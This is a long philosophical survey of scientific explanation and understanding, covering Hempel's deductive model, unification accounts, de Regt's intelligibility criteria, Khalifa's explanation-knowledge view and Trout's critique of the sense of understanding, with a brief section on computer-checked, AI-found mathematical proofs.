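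Hempel replied that a condition can be necessary for an event without explaining it. Only people with a ticket can win the Irish sweepstakes, but nobody explains a man's first prize by saying he bought a ticket. Hempel also thought explanations like Scriven's were incomplete. Strong ultraviolet light causes skin cancer in some people and not in others. When someone develops cancer after such exposure, doctors can infer that she was sensitive to radiation, and her sensitivity and exposure together explain the cancer. If they had known about her sensitivity beforehand, they could have predicted the cancer. Doctors may have no way to detect sensitivity except by waiting to see who becomes ill, but somebody might find another way.

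Who is right seems to depend on which question is asked. If a man with syphilis develops paresis and his healthy brother does not, the syphilis explains the difference between them. It does not explain why he developed paresis when three out of four other untreated patients did not. To explain that, a doctor would look for Hempel's hidden factor. Similarly, the sweepstakes ticket explains why the man won and his brother, who had no ticket, did not.

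Sometimes there may be no hidden factor to find. Half of any large sample of radon decays in 3.82 days, so a given atom has less than a 1% chance of decaying in the next hour. If it does decay, physicists know the law that governs the event, but nothing they know gave them reason to expect it. Hempel wanted an explanation both to bring an event under a law and to show that it was to be expected. Salmon's *The Fourth Decade (1978-87)* credits the philosopher Peter Railton with seeing that only the first is possible here. Railton would keep the first requirement and drop the second. This looks like the better choice, because otherwise physicists could explain why most of the atoms survived the hour but not why a few decayed, although the same law covers both.

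Scriven and Stephen Toulmin raised a similar objection, pointing out that Darwin's theory explains the origin of species, but no biologist has used it to predict a new one. Hempel answered that people confuse the story of evolution with the theory. The story includes the appearance and later extinction of the dinosaurs, but does not explain them. The theory of mutation and natural selection cannot explain the extinction by itself either. Biologists would also need many hypotheses about the dinosaurs' surroundings and competitors, and if they had enough of these to make the extinction probable, they could also have predicted it. Hempel was probably right that people overestimate how much the theory explains in detail, but he assumed that the only prediction that matters is of the event being explained.

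### Patched-up theories

The cases so far concern single explanations, but Maxwell (2017) raised a problem about whole theories. He argued in *Karl Popper, Science and Enlightenment* that tests alone cannot pick out the theories physicists accept, because we can always concoct rivals that fit the evidence better.

In the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly faster than Newton's theory allows. Someone could have patched the theory by saying that Newton's laws hold for everything except Mercury, which moves as astronomers have observed. The patched theory would have fitted the evidence better than Newton's, but physicists would not have taken it seriously. They kept looking for an explanation until Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for the shift.

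Popper could dismiss this patch as ad hoc, because it has no independent tests. Other patches are harder for him to dismiss, such as the theory that masses attract each other until the end of next year and repel each other afterwards. This theory fits all the existing evidence exactly as well as the usual one. It is also independently testable, and its prediction is extremely risky, which Popper counted in a theory's favour. Still, nobody takes the prediction seriously. If the date passed without the change, anyone could propose a later one.

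Maxwell's explanation is that physicists accept only *unified* theories, in which the same laws apply to everything the theory covers, and ignore the others without testing them. He concludes that science assumes, without support from any test, that the universe is such that all badly disunified theories are false. He wants scientists to keep this assumption, but to state it openly and criticise it so that they can improve it.

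Maxwell seems right that something besides test results controls which theories people accept. Engineers who build bridges to last a century trust that gravity will not reverse next year, although no observation so far counts against a patched theory in which it will. Physicists could leave such theories unexamined without assuming anything about the universe, because they cannot examine endlessly many theories and so start with the ones that are easiest to work with. But that would not explain why engineers trust that gravity will not reverse. It is less clear that this trust requires an assumption about the whole universe, since an engineer needs only to assume that gravity will go on as before.

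Unified theories are often intelligible, because they give people fewer laws to master and more places to apply them. But a highly unified theory can still be hard to understand. General relativity, for example, takes years to learn.

### Asking for new predictions

*Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation* (2009), by the philosopher Heather Douglas, proposed a weaker link between explanation and prediction. Douglas accepted that the old claim that the two share a logical form had failed, but thought philosophers had separated them too far in response. Hempel and Oppenheim had written in 1948 that explanations matter because of their "potential predictive force". Hempel left that passage out when he reprinted the paper in 1965, and Douglas wanted to recover the idea.

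On her account, an explanation must help people reach new predictions that they can test, but it need not have enabled them to predict the event it explains. They may deduce the new predictions or reach them by thinking through how a mechanism would behave in a slightly different setting. A prediction can be about the past, as long as the person making it does not yet know the answer.

Evolutionary theory easily meets this requirement. Biologists can use it to predict which fossils they will find in rocks of a given age, that no human fossils will turn up beside a *Tyrannosaurus*, and how similar the genes of two species will be. The Big Bang happened only once, but cosmologists can use it to predict what background radiation they should find. By contrast, Kipling's story of how the leopard got its spots yields no further predictions, and neither does the claim that a fairy caused something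 and will never return.

Douglas's requirement also gives the right results in the earlier cases, if we take "because" to imply something about what would happen if people changed things. If syphilis explains paresis, then treating syphilis early should prevent paresis, and it does. If the storm came because the barometer fell, then pumping the air out of the barometer's jar should bring a storm. If Jones avoided pregnancy because of the pills, he should be at risk when he stops taking them. If the pole is 10 metres tall because of its shadow, it should grow towards evening as the shadow lengthens. These last three predictions are new, easy to test and false.

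This argument depends partly on a reading of "because" that goes beyond anything in R1 to R4. Someone who only deduces the height from the shadow makes no claim about what would happen in the evening. Douglas does not choose between theories of explanation and allows that some good explanations are not causal, so she cannot require this reading in every case.

She also has a partial answer to Maxwell. In her view, the unity, simplicity and scope of an explanation show that people can easily use it to devise tests, which makes it promising for further research. She does not regard these qualities as evidence that it is true. This explains why a physicist would rather work on a unified theory than on a list of exceptions. But the theory that gravity will reverse next year is also very easy to test, so her view does not explain why nobody believes it.

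Douglas gives successful predictions more weight than successful explanations of known facts, because a scientist who already knows a fact may have adjusted the theory to fit it. Douglas and Magnus surveyed the debate in *State of the field* and found that philosophers disagree about how much this matters.

### A contest between rivals

New predictions are most useful when rival explanations lead to different ones. The philosopher Jonah Schupbach built an account of testing on this idea. It begins with two explanations that both account for what people already know but cannot reasonably be accepted together. A good test is an observation that one of them would explain very well and whose absence the other would explain very well. *Put it to the Test* (Boge and Mosig, 2025) adopts this account for explanations that scientists draw from machine-learning models.

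The botanist Robert Brown ran such a test in the nineteenth century, after he saw tiny grains from pollen moving about in water. Either a vital force in living matter or some physical process could have explained the motion. Brown then tried grains of inanimate material. If a vital force were responsible, these should have stayed still, but they moved too.

Schupbach's account needs a measure of how well a hypothesis explains something. Schupbach and Sprenger (2011), in *The Logic of Explanatory Power*, supplied one. They took a powerful explanation to be one that makes the explanandum much less surprising. Let *h* be the hypothesis and *e* the explanandum, and write P(*h*|*e*) for the probability of *h* given that *e* is true. The explanatory power of *h* over *e* is then

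[P(*h*|*e*) − P(*h*|not *e*)] / [P(*h*|*e*) + P(*h*|not *e*)].

The measure of explanatory power runs from −1 to 1. It reaches 1 only when *h* entails *e*, so a deductive explanation has the greatest possible power. A value of 0 means that *h* makes no difference to *e*, and −1 means that *h* rules *e* out.

Brown's test, with invented numbers, shows how the measure works. Suppose someone is sure that one of two hypotheses is right, a physical process (*h*) or a vital force (*h*′), and thinks them equally likely. Let *e* be the observation that inanimate grains dance, and suppose its probability is 0.95 if *h* is true and 0.05 if *h*′ is true.

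- The overall probability of *e* is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.5.
- By Bayes' theorem, P(*h*|*e*) = 0.5 × 0.95 / 0.5 = 0.95.
- Similarly, P(*h*|not *e*) = 0.5 × 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.05.
- The power of *h* over *e* is therefore (0.95 − 0.05) / (0.95 + 0.05) = 0.9.

For the vital force the two probabilities are swapped, so its explanatory power is −0.9. Seeing the inanimate grains move also raises the probability of a physical process from 0.5 to 0.95.

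The measure correctly gives the pills an explanatory power of 0, because once we know that Jones is a man, they do not change the probability that he will become pregnant. It also gives syphilis a high explanatory power over paresis, although Hempel denied that syphilis explains paresis. If 1% of people have untreated syphilis, its power is about 0.985, even though most people with syphilis never develop paresis, because nobody develops it without syphilis. But the sweepstakes ticket scores almost as high. If 1% of people hold a ticket and each ticket has one chance in a million, the power of holding a ticket over winning is about 0.980. The measure therefore does not support Hempel's view that the ticket explains nothing.

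Schupbach and Sprenger would not count this as a failure, because they apply the measure only to hypotheses already known to be explanations. For the same reason, the measure cannot rule out the barometer as an explanation of the storm, since the barometer makes the storm much less surprising. *Causal Explanatory Power* proposes an amended measure without this restriction. The amended measure covers only causes. On this proposal, a cause explains an event exactly when its power over the event is positive.

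Comparing explanations can rank only those that someone has proposed. Brown's result counted against a vital force, but it did not show what physical process caused the motion. In the early twentieth century, Jean Perrin made spheres of resin less than a thousandth of a millimetre across and explained their motion by collisions with still smaller particles. Salmon describes these experiments as crucial to Perrin's case that molecules exist.

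The competing theories can include Maxwell's patched theories, and observation does not always eliminate them. If two theories give every observation so far the same probability, then by Bayes' theorem the odds between them do not change. People who think it absurd that gravity will reverse next year must therefore have given that theory a very low probability before they looked at any evidence, which Bayes' theorem allows but does not justify.

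### Computer-checked proofs

Mathematics offers a limited parallel to these cases, since a theorem is not an empirical fact and a proof does not explain why something happened. Mathematicians can now establish that one statement follows from others more completely than any scientist can. They write a proof in a formal language, and a program such as Lean checks that every step follows from the ones before. If the proof passes, the theorem follows from the axioms, whether or not anyone understands why.

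In September 2026, 25 Fields Medal winners, including Terence Tao, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but objected to companies using famous problems as a benchmark. They wrote that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal, which is understanding. This objection is not a reason to reject a checked proof that nobody understands, since the theorem would still be true and other mathematicians could rely on it. They would accept the theorem because it had been deduced, but would not regard the work as finished until they understood the proof.

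A proof can be both intelligible and testable. In early November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about quantum computers. The theorem means that, on most random inputs, a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions about a body of data with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. According to *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, 2026), the company's AI system found the proof on the third day of a run. The proof checker Lean certified it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, after whom the conjecture is partly named, reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it. The certificate had already established that the theorem was true, but the experts had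 to understand the proof to know why.

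## Explanation as a source of understanding

Deducibility and testability concern how an explanans relates to its explanandum and to the evidence, but neither accounts for why explanations help people understand the world better. In *Explanation and Scientific Understanding* (1974), Michael Friedman complained that other philosophers had neglected this question. Hempel gave a precise account of explanation but said little about understanding, which Scriven and Toulmin discussed at length without making clear what an explanation is.

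Hempel suggested that an explanation provides understanding by showing that the event was to be expected. Friedman answered that expecting something is different from understanding it. For example, a falling barometer gives people reason to expect a storm, but it does not help them understand why the storm happens. Hempel's suggestion works even less well for laws. The regularity that water turns to steam when it gets hot enough does not happen at any particular time, so nobody can expect it in advance. People can only have good reason to believe it, and most believe it firmly without knowing why it is true.

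Hempel left understanding out of his four conditions because it varies from person to person. Friedman thought this confused the psychological with the subjective. Understanding is psychological because it is a state of mind, but it need not be subjective. Rational belief is also psychological, yet if certain evidence makes it rational for one person to believe that smoking causes cancer, it makes it rational for anyone else with the same evidence. There might be an equally objective sense of "understanding".

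Friedman looked for something that explanations in every period of science have in common. Like Hempel, he ruled out familiarity, since everybody is familiar with refrigerators but few people understand them. He also rejected Scriven's proposal that an explanation connects a puzzling fact with something people already understand, because physicists explain many things by the behaviour of fundamental particles, and nobody understands why those particles behave as they do.

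### Fewer brute facts

Friedman's main example was the kinetic theory of gases, according to which a gas consists of moving molecules that obey the laws of mechanics. Physicists can use this theory to derive the Boyle-Charles law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature. Friedman argued that if they could derive nothing else, they would understand gases no better than before, because they would have replaced one *brute fact* with another. A brute fact is one they must accept without explanation.

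But the theory also yields Graham's law (light gases spread faster than heavy ones) and the amounts of heat needed to warm different gases. Physicists once had to accept these as three separate facts, and now they need to accept only that molecules obey the laws of mechanics, which also cover falling stones and planets. For Friedman this is the essence of scientific explanation, because people understand the world better when they have fewer independent facts to accept without explanation.

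This kind of understanding is global, because it concerns people's whole picture of nature rather than single facts. Friedman could therefore answer the old complaint that science only replaces one mystery with another. The facts that remain may be as mysterious as the ones they replace, even as strange as those of quantum mechanics, but there are fewer of them.

### How to count laws

The idea depends on counting laws, which is harder than it looks. Someone could join Boyle's law, Graham's law and Kepler's laws with the word "and" and announce that there is now only one law. It is tempting to reply that the long sentence is really several laws. But logicians can split any sentence. The laws of mechanics, for example, are equivalent to this pair:

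1. The planets obey Kepler's laws.
2. If the planets obey Kepler's laws, then all bodies obey the laws of mechanics.

Friedman's solution was to ask what grounds people have for accepting each part. Astronomers had grounds for accepting Kepler's laws before anyone had the laws of mechanics. But the only reason to accept the second sentence of the pair is that it follows from the laws of mechanics, so the pair does not count as two laws. Boyle's law and Kepler's laws do count as two, because experiments on air support the first and observations of the sky support the second.

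Roche and Sober, in *Explanation = unification*, restate the resulting definition. A law X explains a law Y if and only if

- X entails Y;
- people have sufficient grounds for accepting Y that are not sufficient for accepting X;
- X is *atomic*, meaning that nobody can split it into two laws that people can accept independently of X;
- X has at least two consequences that people can accept independently of X and of each other.

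Kepler's laws combined with Boyle's law do not explain Kepler's laws, because the combination is not atomic. This deals with the problem that Hempel and Oppenheim had left unsolved.

Philip Kitcher showed in 1976 that Friedman's definition excludes too much. A gas that expands without taking in heat gets colder, as air does when it rushes out of a tyre. Physicists explain the law for such expansion by combining the Boyle-Charles law with the first law of thermodynamics, the conservation of energy. They have separate evidence for each, so the combination isn't atomic and, under Friedman's definition, cannot explain anything.

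Roche and Sober accept that this refutes the definition, but they can repair it by requiring every part of the explanans to contribute to the deduction. Kepler's laws follow from "Kepler's laws and Boyle's law" whatever one puts in place of Boyle's law, so Boyle's law contributes nothing. In Kitcher's example, both laws contribute. The same requirement would exclude John Jones's birth-control pills.

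Their own objection is more serious. Two physicists could accept exactly the same laws on different evidence. One tested Kepler's laws and Boyle's law separately before learning mechanics, while the other has evidence only for mechanics and accepts the rest because it follows. By Friedman's definition, mechanics explains Kepler's laws for the first physicist but not for the second, although Friedman wanted an account on which explanation doesn't depend on who is asking. If two laws instead count as independent whenever *possible* evidence could support one without the other, then no law is atomic, and so no law explains anything. For example, "All copper expands when heated" splits into a law about copper north of the equator and a law about the rest, and someone could have evidence for either half alone.

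Roche and Sober also doubt that explanations always unify. A rose and a fire hydrant may both be red, but the correct explanation gives each a separate cause.

Kitcher kept Friedman's idea of unification but counted patterns of argument instead. In *Explanatory Unification and Causal Structure* he credits Friedman's essay with redirecting his thinking. On his account, people understand more when they can derive many facts by reusing a few patterns. In one such pattern, an outside agent enters a cell by a certain pathway and disrupts it, so the cell stops doing its job. Doctors can apply this pattern to different bacteria and viruses. Unlike Friedman's account, Kitcher's has the drawback that only the most unifying explanation of a fact counts as an explanation at all.

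Friedman identified something that people gain from the kinetic theory and would not gain from a longer list of gas laws. But a theory can reduce the number of brute facts and still be too difficult for some people to reason with, as general relativity shows.

### Facts, subjects and theories

Friedman's global understanding is close to objectual understanding, which people can have without explanations of the individual facts. Someone who understands a city's underground railway can say which stations will become crowded if a line closes, but may not know why the engineers put the lines where they did.

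Lawler (2018), in *Understanding, explanation, and intelligibility*, notes that de Regt's account is mainly about understanding why, and about what it takes for a scientific community, more than an individual, to have that understanding.

Understanding a theory is different again. The philosopher Michael Strevens describes it as being able to construct, or at least grasp, the explanations the theory would provide if it were true. A historian of chemistry who understands the phlogiston theory can say that, on this theory, a candle in a closed jar goes out because the air has taken up all the phlogiston it can hold. But that does not help her understand why the candle goes out, because there is no phlogiston. A child who has learned that the flame used up too much of the oxygen understands why it goes out a little better, even if he knows no chemical theory.

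### Reasoning without calculating

De Regt and Dieks made understanding a theory the key to understanding why. They proposed two criteria, which de Regt later refined in his 2017 book:

- **Intelligibility:** a theory is intelligible to scientists in a certain context if they can recognise its characteristic qualitative consequences, in at least one representation of the theory, without exact calculation.
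- **Understanding a phenomenon:** scientists understand a phenomenon if and only if there is an explanation of it that rests on an intelligible theory, fits the observations and does not contradict itself.

Applying a theory takes skill. By Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, but almost nothing about pendulums follows from that alone. A physicist has to decide which forces act on the bob and which are small enough to ignore, and there is no general procedure for deciding. Ducheyne, in *Understanding (in) Newton's Argument for Universal Gravitation*, adds that for de Regt and Dieks this intuitive grasp comes before the detailed calculations and motivates and directs them.

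Their example comes from Ludwig Boltzmann's lectures on gases. Suppose someone heats a gas in a sealed container.

1. The molecules move faster on average.
2. A faster molecule hits the wall harder.
3. It also crosses the container sooner, so it hits the walls more often.
4. The pressure is the combined effect of these impacts, so it rises.

The calculation follows the same reasoning. ComPADRE's *Kinetic theory* calculates the pressure from the force of each impact and the number of impacts per second. Both grow in proportion to the speed *v* of the molecules, so the pressure grows in proportion to *v*². Doubling the absolute temperature doubles the average of *v*² and therefore the pressure. A physicist needs the calculation to find that the pressure doubles, but can see without it that the pressure rises. If the algebra gave a lower pressure, she would know to look for a mistake.

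She can also use the same picture for new cases. If someone pushes a piston into the container and keeps the temperature the same, the molecules travel a shorter distance between impacts, so they hit the walls more often and the pressure again rises. In the eighteenth century, Daniel Bernoulli imagined particles of air pushing a piston upwards, according to Visionlearning's *Physical States and Properties*.

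The first criterion uses "if" rather than "only if", so a theory that meets it is intelligible, but a theory that fails it may still be intelligible in some other way. Anyone who hopes to use intelligibility as a check on explanation therefore can't reject a theory just because it fails this criterion. Lawler points this out and adds that the criterion describes a sign of intelligibility more than a condition for it. Similarly, winning races is a sign of a runner's fitness but not what her fitness consists in.

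Lawler also notes that the criterion commits de Regt to the view that a mere correlation can provide understanding. A sailor who knows only that storms follow falling barometers can see what the rule implies without calculating. If that is enough for intelligibility, the criterion doesn't distinguish the sailor's rule from the meteorologist's theory. De Regt could reply that the meteorologist can recognise many more consequences. That would make intelligibility a matter of degree, which he seems to want, but neither criterion includes degrees.

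### Gravity without contact

Newton's theory of gravity passed a demanding test early on. In the last edition of the *Principia*, his main work on mechanics, Newton calculated how far the Moon falls towards the Earth in one minute, that is, how far its orbit bends away from a straight line. Ducheyne reconstructs the result as 15.009 Paris feet (an old French unit), or 15.093 after correcting for the Sun's pull.

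The Moon is about 60 times as far from the centre of the Earth as the ground is. If gravity weakens with the square of the distance, it should be 60 × 60 = 3,600 times as strong at the ground as at the Moon. The distance a body falls grows with the square of the time, so a stone should fall as far in one second as the Moon falls in one minute, or 15.093 Paris feet. The Dutch physicist Christiaan Huygens had used pendulums to measure how far a stone falls in one second and found it to be 15.0956 Paris feet.

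The agreement looks a little better than it should, because Newton chose the convenient figure of 60 from several estimates of the Moon's distance. Without the correction for the Sun, the other estimates he listed give results between about 14.6 and 15.5 feet. Huygens's measurement still falls well inside that range.

Huygens remained unconvinced after reading the first edition, which already made this comparison. According to *Newton's scientific method and the universal law of gravitation*, he admired Newton's achievement but was sceptical because attraction contradicted the mechanical philosophy. That philosophy held that bodies can move one another only by contact. Huygens himself explained weight by a very fine matter that whirls round the Earth in all directions and pushes other bodies down. He could picture how that worked, but not how the Earth might pull on the Moon across empty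 space.

Newton argued in his defence that an explanation can cite a cause without explaining that cause. A person can understand how the wheels of a clock drive one another without knowing why the weight that drives them is heavy. If every explanation also had to explain the cause it cites, and the cause of that cause, nobody could explain anything until they had reached the first cause. Friedman made much the same point about fundamental particles more than two centuries later.

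Physicists eventually came to see attraction as intelligible. In 1847 Hermann von Helmholtz wrote that nature would be completely comprehensible only if scientists could trace every phenomenon to forces of attraction and repulsion that depend on distance alone. Huygens had found this kind of force absurd, but Helmholtz made it a requirement for understanding. Later in the century Lord Kelvin set a different standard, saying that the test of whether we understand a subject in physics is whether we can make a mechanical model of it. The philosopher N. R. Hanson, whom Friedman discusses, described a common pattern in which physicists first treat a new theory as a "black box" that merely gives the right numbers. As its successes accumulate they come to respect it, and eventually it becomes a "glass box", their example of what an intelligible theory looks like.

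De Regt takes such changes as evidence that intelligibility depends on context, a view he still defends in *Understanding in science and beyond* (2025). Ducheyne instead uses the case of Huygens to argue that de Regt and Dieks ask for too much when they require scientists to have both the right skills and a theory with qualities they value. In his view, scientists can understand one another's theories, qualitatively and quantitatively, even when they disagree about what counts as a proper explanation.

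Calculations of the Earth's shape support Ducheyne. Newton calculated that the Earth's spin should flatten it at the poles by about one part in 230, while Huygens calculated one part in 578. Huygens traced the difference to Newton's assumption that every small part of matter attracts every other. He rejected this assumption but knew how to reason with it.

By the first criterion, then, Newton's theory was intelligible to Huygens. He objected that gravity could not really work that way. A defender of de Regt and Dieks could say that Huygens understood the theory but that it didn't help him understand why stones fall, because he didn't believe it. That is plausible, but neither of their criteria mentions belief. In *Towards Ideal Understanding*, Hubert and Malfatti list something like belief, "reasonable endorsement", as a condition of ideal understanding, separate from intelligibility.

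The case also shows a danger of using intelligibility as a check on theories. If physicists had rejected every theory that their best colleagues found absurd, they would have rejected Newton's. But Huygens's demand for intelligibility did some good, since it led him to a rival value for the shape of the Earth, which others could measure.

### Waves and matrices

By 1926 physicists had two versions of quantum mechanics. Werner Heisenberg, Max Born and Pascual Jordan developed the first in 1925. It used matrices, which are tables of numbers, to calculate the light that atoms give out, but it offered no picture of what the atoms' electrons were doing. Erwin Schrödinger published the second in 1926, and it described the electron by a wave. He soon argued that the two were mathematically equivalent, so no experiment could favour one over the other.

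Many physicists preferred the waves, because they had worked with waves for years and could reason about them. Suppose an electron is trapped between two walls. Its wave has to fit between them, as the vibration of a guitar string has to fit between the string's fixed ends. Only certain wavelengths fit, so the electron can have only certain energies. If someone moves the walls closer together, the waves get shorter. Shorter waves go with higher energies, so all the energies rise. The exact formula is

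*E* = *n*²*h*²/(8*mL*²),

where *n* is 1, 2, 3 and so on, *h* is Planck's constant, *m* is the electron's mass and *L* is the distance between the walls. Halving the distance makes every energy four times as large. As with Boltzmann's gas, the picture shows the direction of the change and the formula supplies the amount. A physicist can get the same energies from matrices, but only after a good deal of algebra that suggests no such picture.

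The first criterion mentions representations because the same people can find a theory intelligible in one form and not in another. The waves also have limits. The wave for two electrons depends on six coordinates, three for each electron, so it isn't a wave in ordinary space and nobody can picture it in the same way.

Heisenberg replied in 1927 that pictures were not essential. He held that physicists understand a theory intuitively if they can see its experimental consequences qualitatively in simple cases and the theory contains no contradictions. De Regt and Dieks's criterion is very similar, and by that standard many physicists now find quantum mechanics intelligible. Yet Richard Feynman, who could reason with it as well as anybody, said that nobody understands it, a remark that Höhl, in *Scientific Understanding*, cites as a sign of how contested the concept of understanding is. Feynman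 could use the theory without knowing how nature can be like that, and the criterion covers only the ability to use it.

In this episode, intelligibility influenced which form of the theory physicists worked with. It was only a mild control, because both forms gave the same correct predictions and nobody had to choose between an intelligible theory and an accurate one.

### Does understanding add anything?

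Some philosophers doubt that understanding why needs a theory of its own. Strevens holds that to understand why something happens is simply to grasp a correct explanation of it. Khalifa's *EMU Defended* goes further and challenges anyone to find an important idea about scientific understanding that philosophers could not express in terms of knowledge of explanations. On the simplest version of his view, a person understands why something happened if she knows that the explanans is true, that the explanandum is true, and how the first explains the second.

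One difficulty is that people can learn explanations by heart. Mark Newman describes someone who has memorised that a plane can fly because the air pressure differs above and below its wings, but who has no answer when asked how a hang-glider stays up. She seems to know the explanation without understanding it. In *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding*, Newman treats understanding as a further achievement beyond having an explanation.

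Khalifa replies that a person who can also explain how hang-gliders fly knows more explanations, so she differs from the memoriser only in how much she knows. She probably also knows more about the aeroplane, he adds, such as which features of the wing produce the difference in pressure. He accepts that this takes ability, but only the ability that anyone needs to know a correct explanation, such as being able to tell it from incorrect ones.

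The second reply is stronger. The first does not easily account for explanations that people work out on the spot. Someone who has never thought about hang-gliders does not yet know why they fly, but if she understands wings, she can work it out in seconds. It seems odd to say that she understood aeroplanes better only after somebody asked her. Khalifa would presumably say that she already knew the general principle. If so, knowing an explanation well includes being ready to use it on new cases, which is very nearly what de Regt means by finding a theory intelligible.

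Khalifa and de Regt therefore disagree less about who understands than about terminology. But Khalifa applies only the ordinary standards for a correct explanation, and thinks a person who cannot follow such an explanation needs to learn more. De Regt would also consider whether the theory is in a form that scientists can use.

### Understanding without an explanation

Peter Lipton separated the two ideas from the other side. He argued that people can have some understanding of why a thing is so although they have no explanation of it. Khalifa, in *The Role of Explanation in Understanding*, discusses his cases, which include these:

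- **The orrery.** An orrery is a mechanical model of the solar system. A student who watches one sees why Mars sometimes appears to move backwards across the sky, but cannot put it into words.
- **Falling stones.** Galileo supposed that heavy stones fall faster than light ones and imagined tying a light stone to a heavy one. The light stone should hold the heavy one back, so the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy stone alone. But the pair weighs more than the heavy stone, so it should also fall faster. Since it cannot do both, weight must make no difference. The argument shows that this has to be so without saying what makes it so.
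- **The fixed fight.** Baker is the better boxer but has agreed to lose to Able in the tenth round. In the fifth, Able knocks him out with a lucky punch. Someone who knows only about the fix has the wrong explanation of Able's victory, but does understand that Able was going to win anyway.
- **Worked examples.** A physics student who has studied enough solved problems can see that a new problem resembles an old one. She grasps how the two fit together without being able to state what they share.

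Khalifa accepts that these people understand something. His reply is that explanation is the *ideal* of understanding, the standard by which we measure the other ways of getting it. In each case there is some correct explanation that would give the person everything they already have and more. A spectator who knows about both the fix and the punch understands the fight better than one who knows only about the fix. Galileo ruled out one possible explanation of how stones fall. A modern physicist can rule it out too, and can add that gravity pulls on a stone in proportion to its mass *m*, so that its acceleration is

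force/mass = *mg*/*m* = *g*,

which is the same for every stone.

The orrery example needs a different answer, because the student may lack only the words. Khalifa offers a dilemma. If being able to put a cause into words is a benefit, a student who can do so understands more. If it isn't, there is no reason to deny that the silent student has an explanation. A mute person can explain in sign language how a switch starts a machine, and someone who demonstrates the switch with gestures is doing nearly the same thing.

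This works as a defence of explanation, but the comparison is a little unfair. Khalifa's better-informed student can both use the orrery and describe what it shows, so she understands more than someone who can only use it or only recite the description. This doesn't show that the explanation alone would provide more understanding than the model alone. Khalifa's reply also requires only that a better explanation could be known, and until somebody finds it, people have to rely on the orrery.

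### The empirical requirement

Even on de Regt's account, understanding requires consistency and agreement with the observations as well as intelligibility. Lawler reports that he treats these two further requirements as more or less self-evident and says little about them. Without them, though, his account would imply that a community that reasoned fluently with the phlogiston theory understood burning.

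It is less clear how strict de Regt's requirements are. In his review of the 2017 book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Khalifa pointed out that de Regt calls them values, which scientists may rank and apply differently from case to case. Some flexibility is sensible, since astronomers were right to keep Newton's theory even though Mercury's orbit disagreed with it slightly. But if scientists may relax the empirical requirement whenever a theory is sufficiently intelligible, the requirement no longer protects them from theories that are intelligible but wrong.

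De Regt uses the requirement to exclude intelligent design, the claim that living things show the work of a designer. He argues that its principles don't help anyone construct specific explanations that fit the facts. Khalifa finds this hard to reconcile with de Regt's acceptance of psychology and sociology, whose principles are also loose.

It is also unclear whether de Regt would count an account that fits the facts but rests on no intelligible theory as an explanation. Lawler reads de Regt as allowing that it may be one and denying only that it provides understanding. Khalifa finds passages in which de Regt seems to use intelligibility to decide what counts as an explanation. For example, de Regt says that in some contexts a flagpole's shadow does explain the flagpole's height. On the first reading, scientists should keep an unintelligible account and try to make it usable, while on the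 second they should not accept it as an explanation.

The first reading fits the history of gravity better. Physicists used Newton's theory for decades while many of them still found attraction hard to accept, and the evidence for the theory grew. In 1758 Alexis Clairaut calculated how far the pulls of Jupiter and Saturn would delay the return of Halley's comet, and the comet rounded the Sun within about a month of the date he gave. Huygens's whirling matter was still as easy to picture, but nobody had derived the delay from it.

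## How far a sense of understanding can be trusted

Intelligibility can serve as a check on explanations only if people know whether they can really reason with an explanation or only feel that they can. The philosopher Charles Peirce compared a good explanation to a key turning in a lock. Trout (2002) pointed out in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* that alchemists surely had the same feeling of fit, even though their explanations were wrong.

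### Trout's argument

Trout's argument has four steps:

1. People treat the feeling of understanding as a sign that an explanation is good, and often stop looking for other explanations once they have it.
2. The feeling is a useful sign only if it goes with accurate explanations more than with inaccurate ones.
3. In many cases the feeling comes from hindsight and overconfidence, which affect people whether or not they are right.
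4. So the feeling cannot serve as a standard for explanations.

*Hindsight bias* is the tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was once you know it. Trout describes a 1972 study by the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union, they asked people how likely various outcomes were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Afterwards they asked the same people to recall their estimates. When people thought that something had happened, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they had. Three to six months after the trip, 84% of them showed the bias.

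People who explain an event are in the same position, because they already know the outcome. Trout suggests a demonstration in which someone tells a colleague that psychologists have found that people are more likely to help a stranger when many others are present. The colleague will probably call this obvious and explain why it happens, only to be told that the psychologists found the opposite. As with the bombed town, people can easily make sense of either result. A later review, *Hindsight bias* (2012), adds that people may mistake the ease of understanding an outcome for a sign that it was always likely, and then neglect other reasonable explanations.

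Trout cites a study of overconfidence in which people answered questions about causes of death and gave the odds that they were right. Someone who gives odds of 100 to 1 should be right about 99% of the time, but these people were right only 73% of the time at those odds. When they gave odds between 10,000 to 1 and 1,000,000 to 1, they were right 85% to 90% of the time. Psychologists have also found overconfidence in physicists, economists and demographers working on their own subjects, so expertise doesn't eliminate it.

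These figures support less than Trout concludes. People were far too confident, but they were right more often when they felt surer, so their confidence was still some guide to their accuracy. The studies also did not ask anyone to explain anything, as Ylikoski (2009) points out in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*. Ylikoski adds that other psychologists have criticised the methods behind the general finding of overconfidence. Trout gives good reason not to stop looking for explanations just because one feels right, but he does not show that the feeling carries no information.

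### A feeling and an ability

In *Discussion Note*, De Regt (2004) responded to Trout's challenge and defended a practical conception of understanding. On his account, intelligibility depends on skill, not on a feeling of understanding, so he can accept that the feeling is unreliable and still keep intelligibility as a standard.

Despite this dispute, Trout and de Regt both identify understanding by what people can do, such as answering questions and making predictions, according to *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding*. Trout even thinks that people can understand something without feeling that they do. In one group of experiments, volunteers listened to various people speak words over several days. Later they recognised words faster and more accurately when the same people spoke them. They had learned the speakers' voices without noticing, and Trout counts this as a form of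 understanding.

Trout and de Regt disagree mainly about truth. Trout thinks that only an explanation's accuracy can make the feeling of understanding a valid sign of actual understanding. In *Scientific understanding truth or dare*, de Regt argues that understanding a phenomenon is the skill of using a theory to predict how the phenomenon will behave, and that the theory need not be true.

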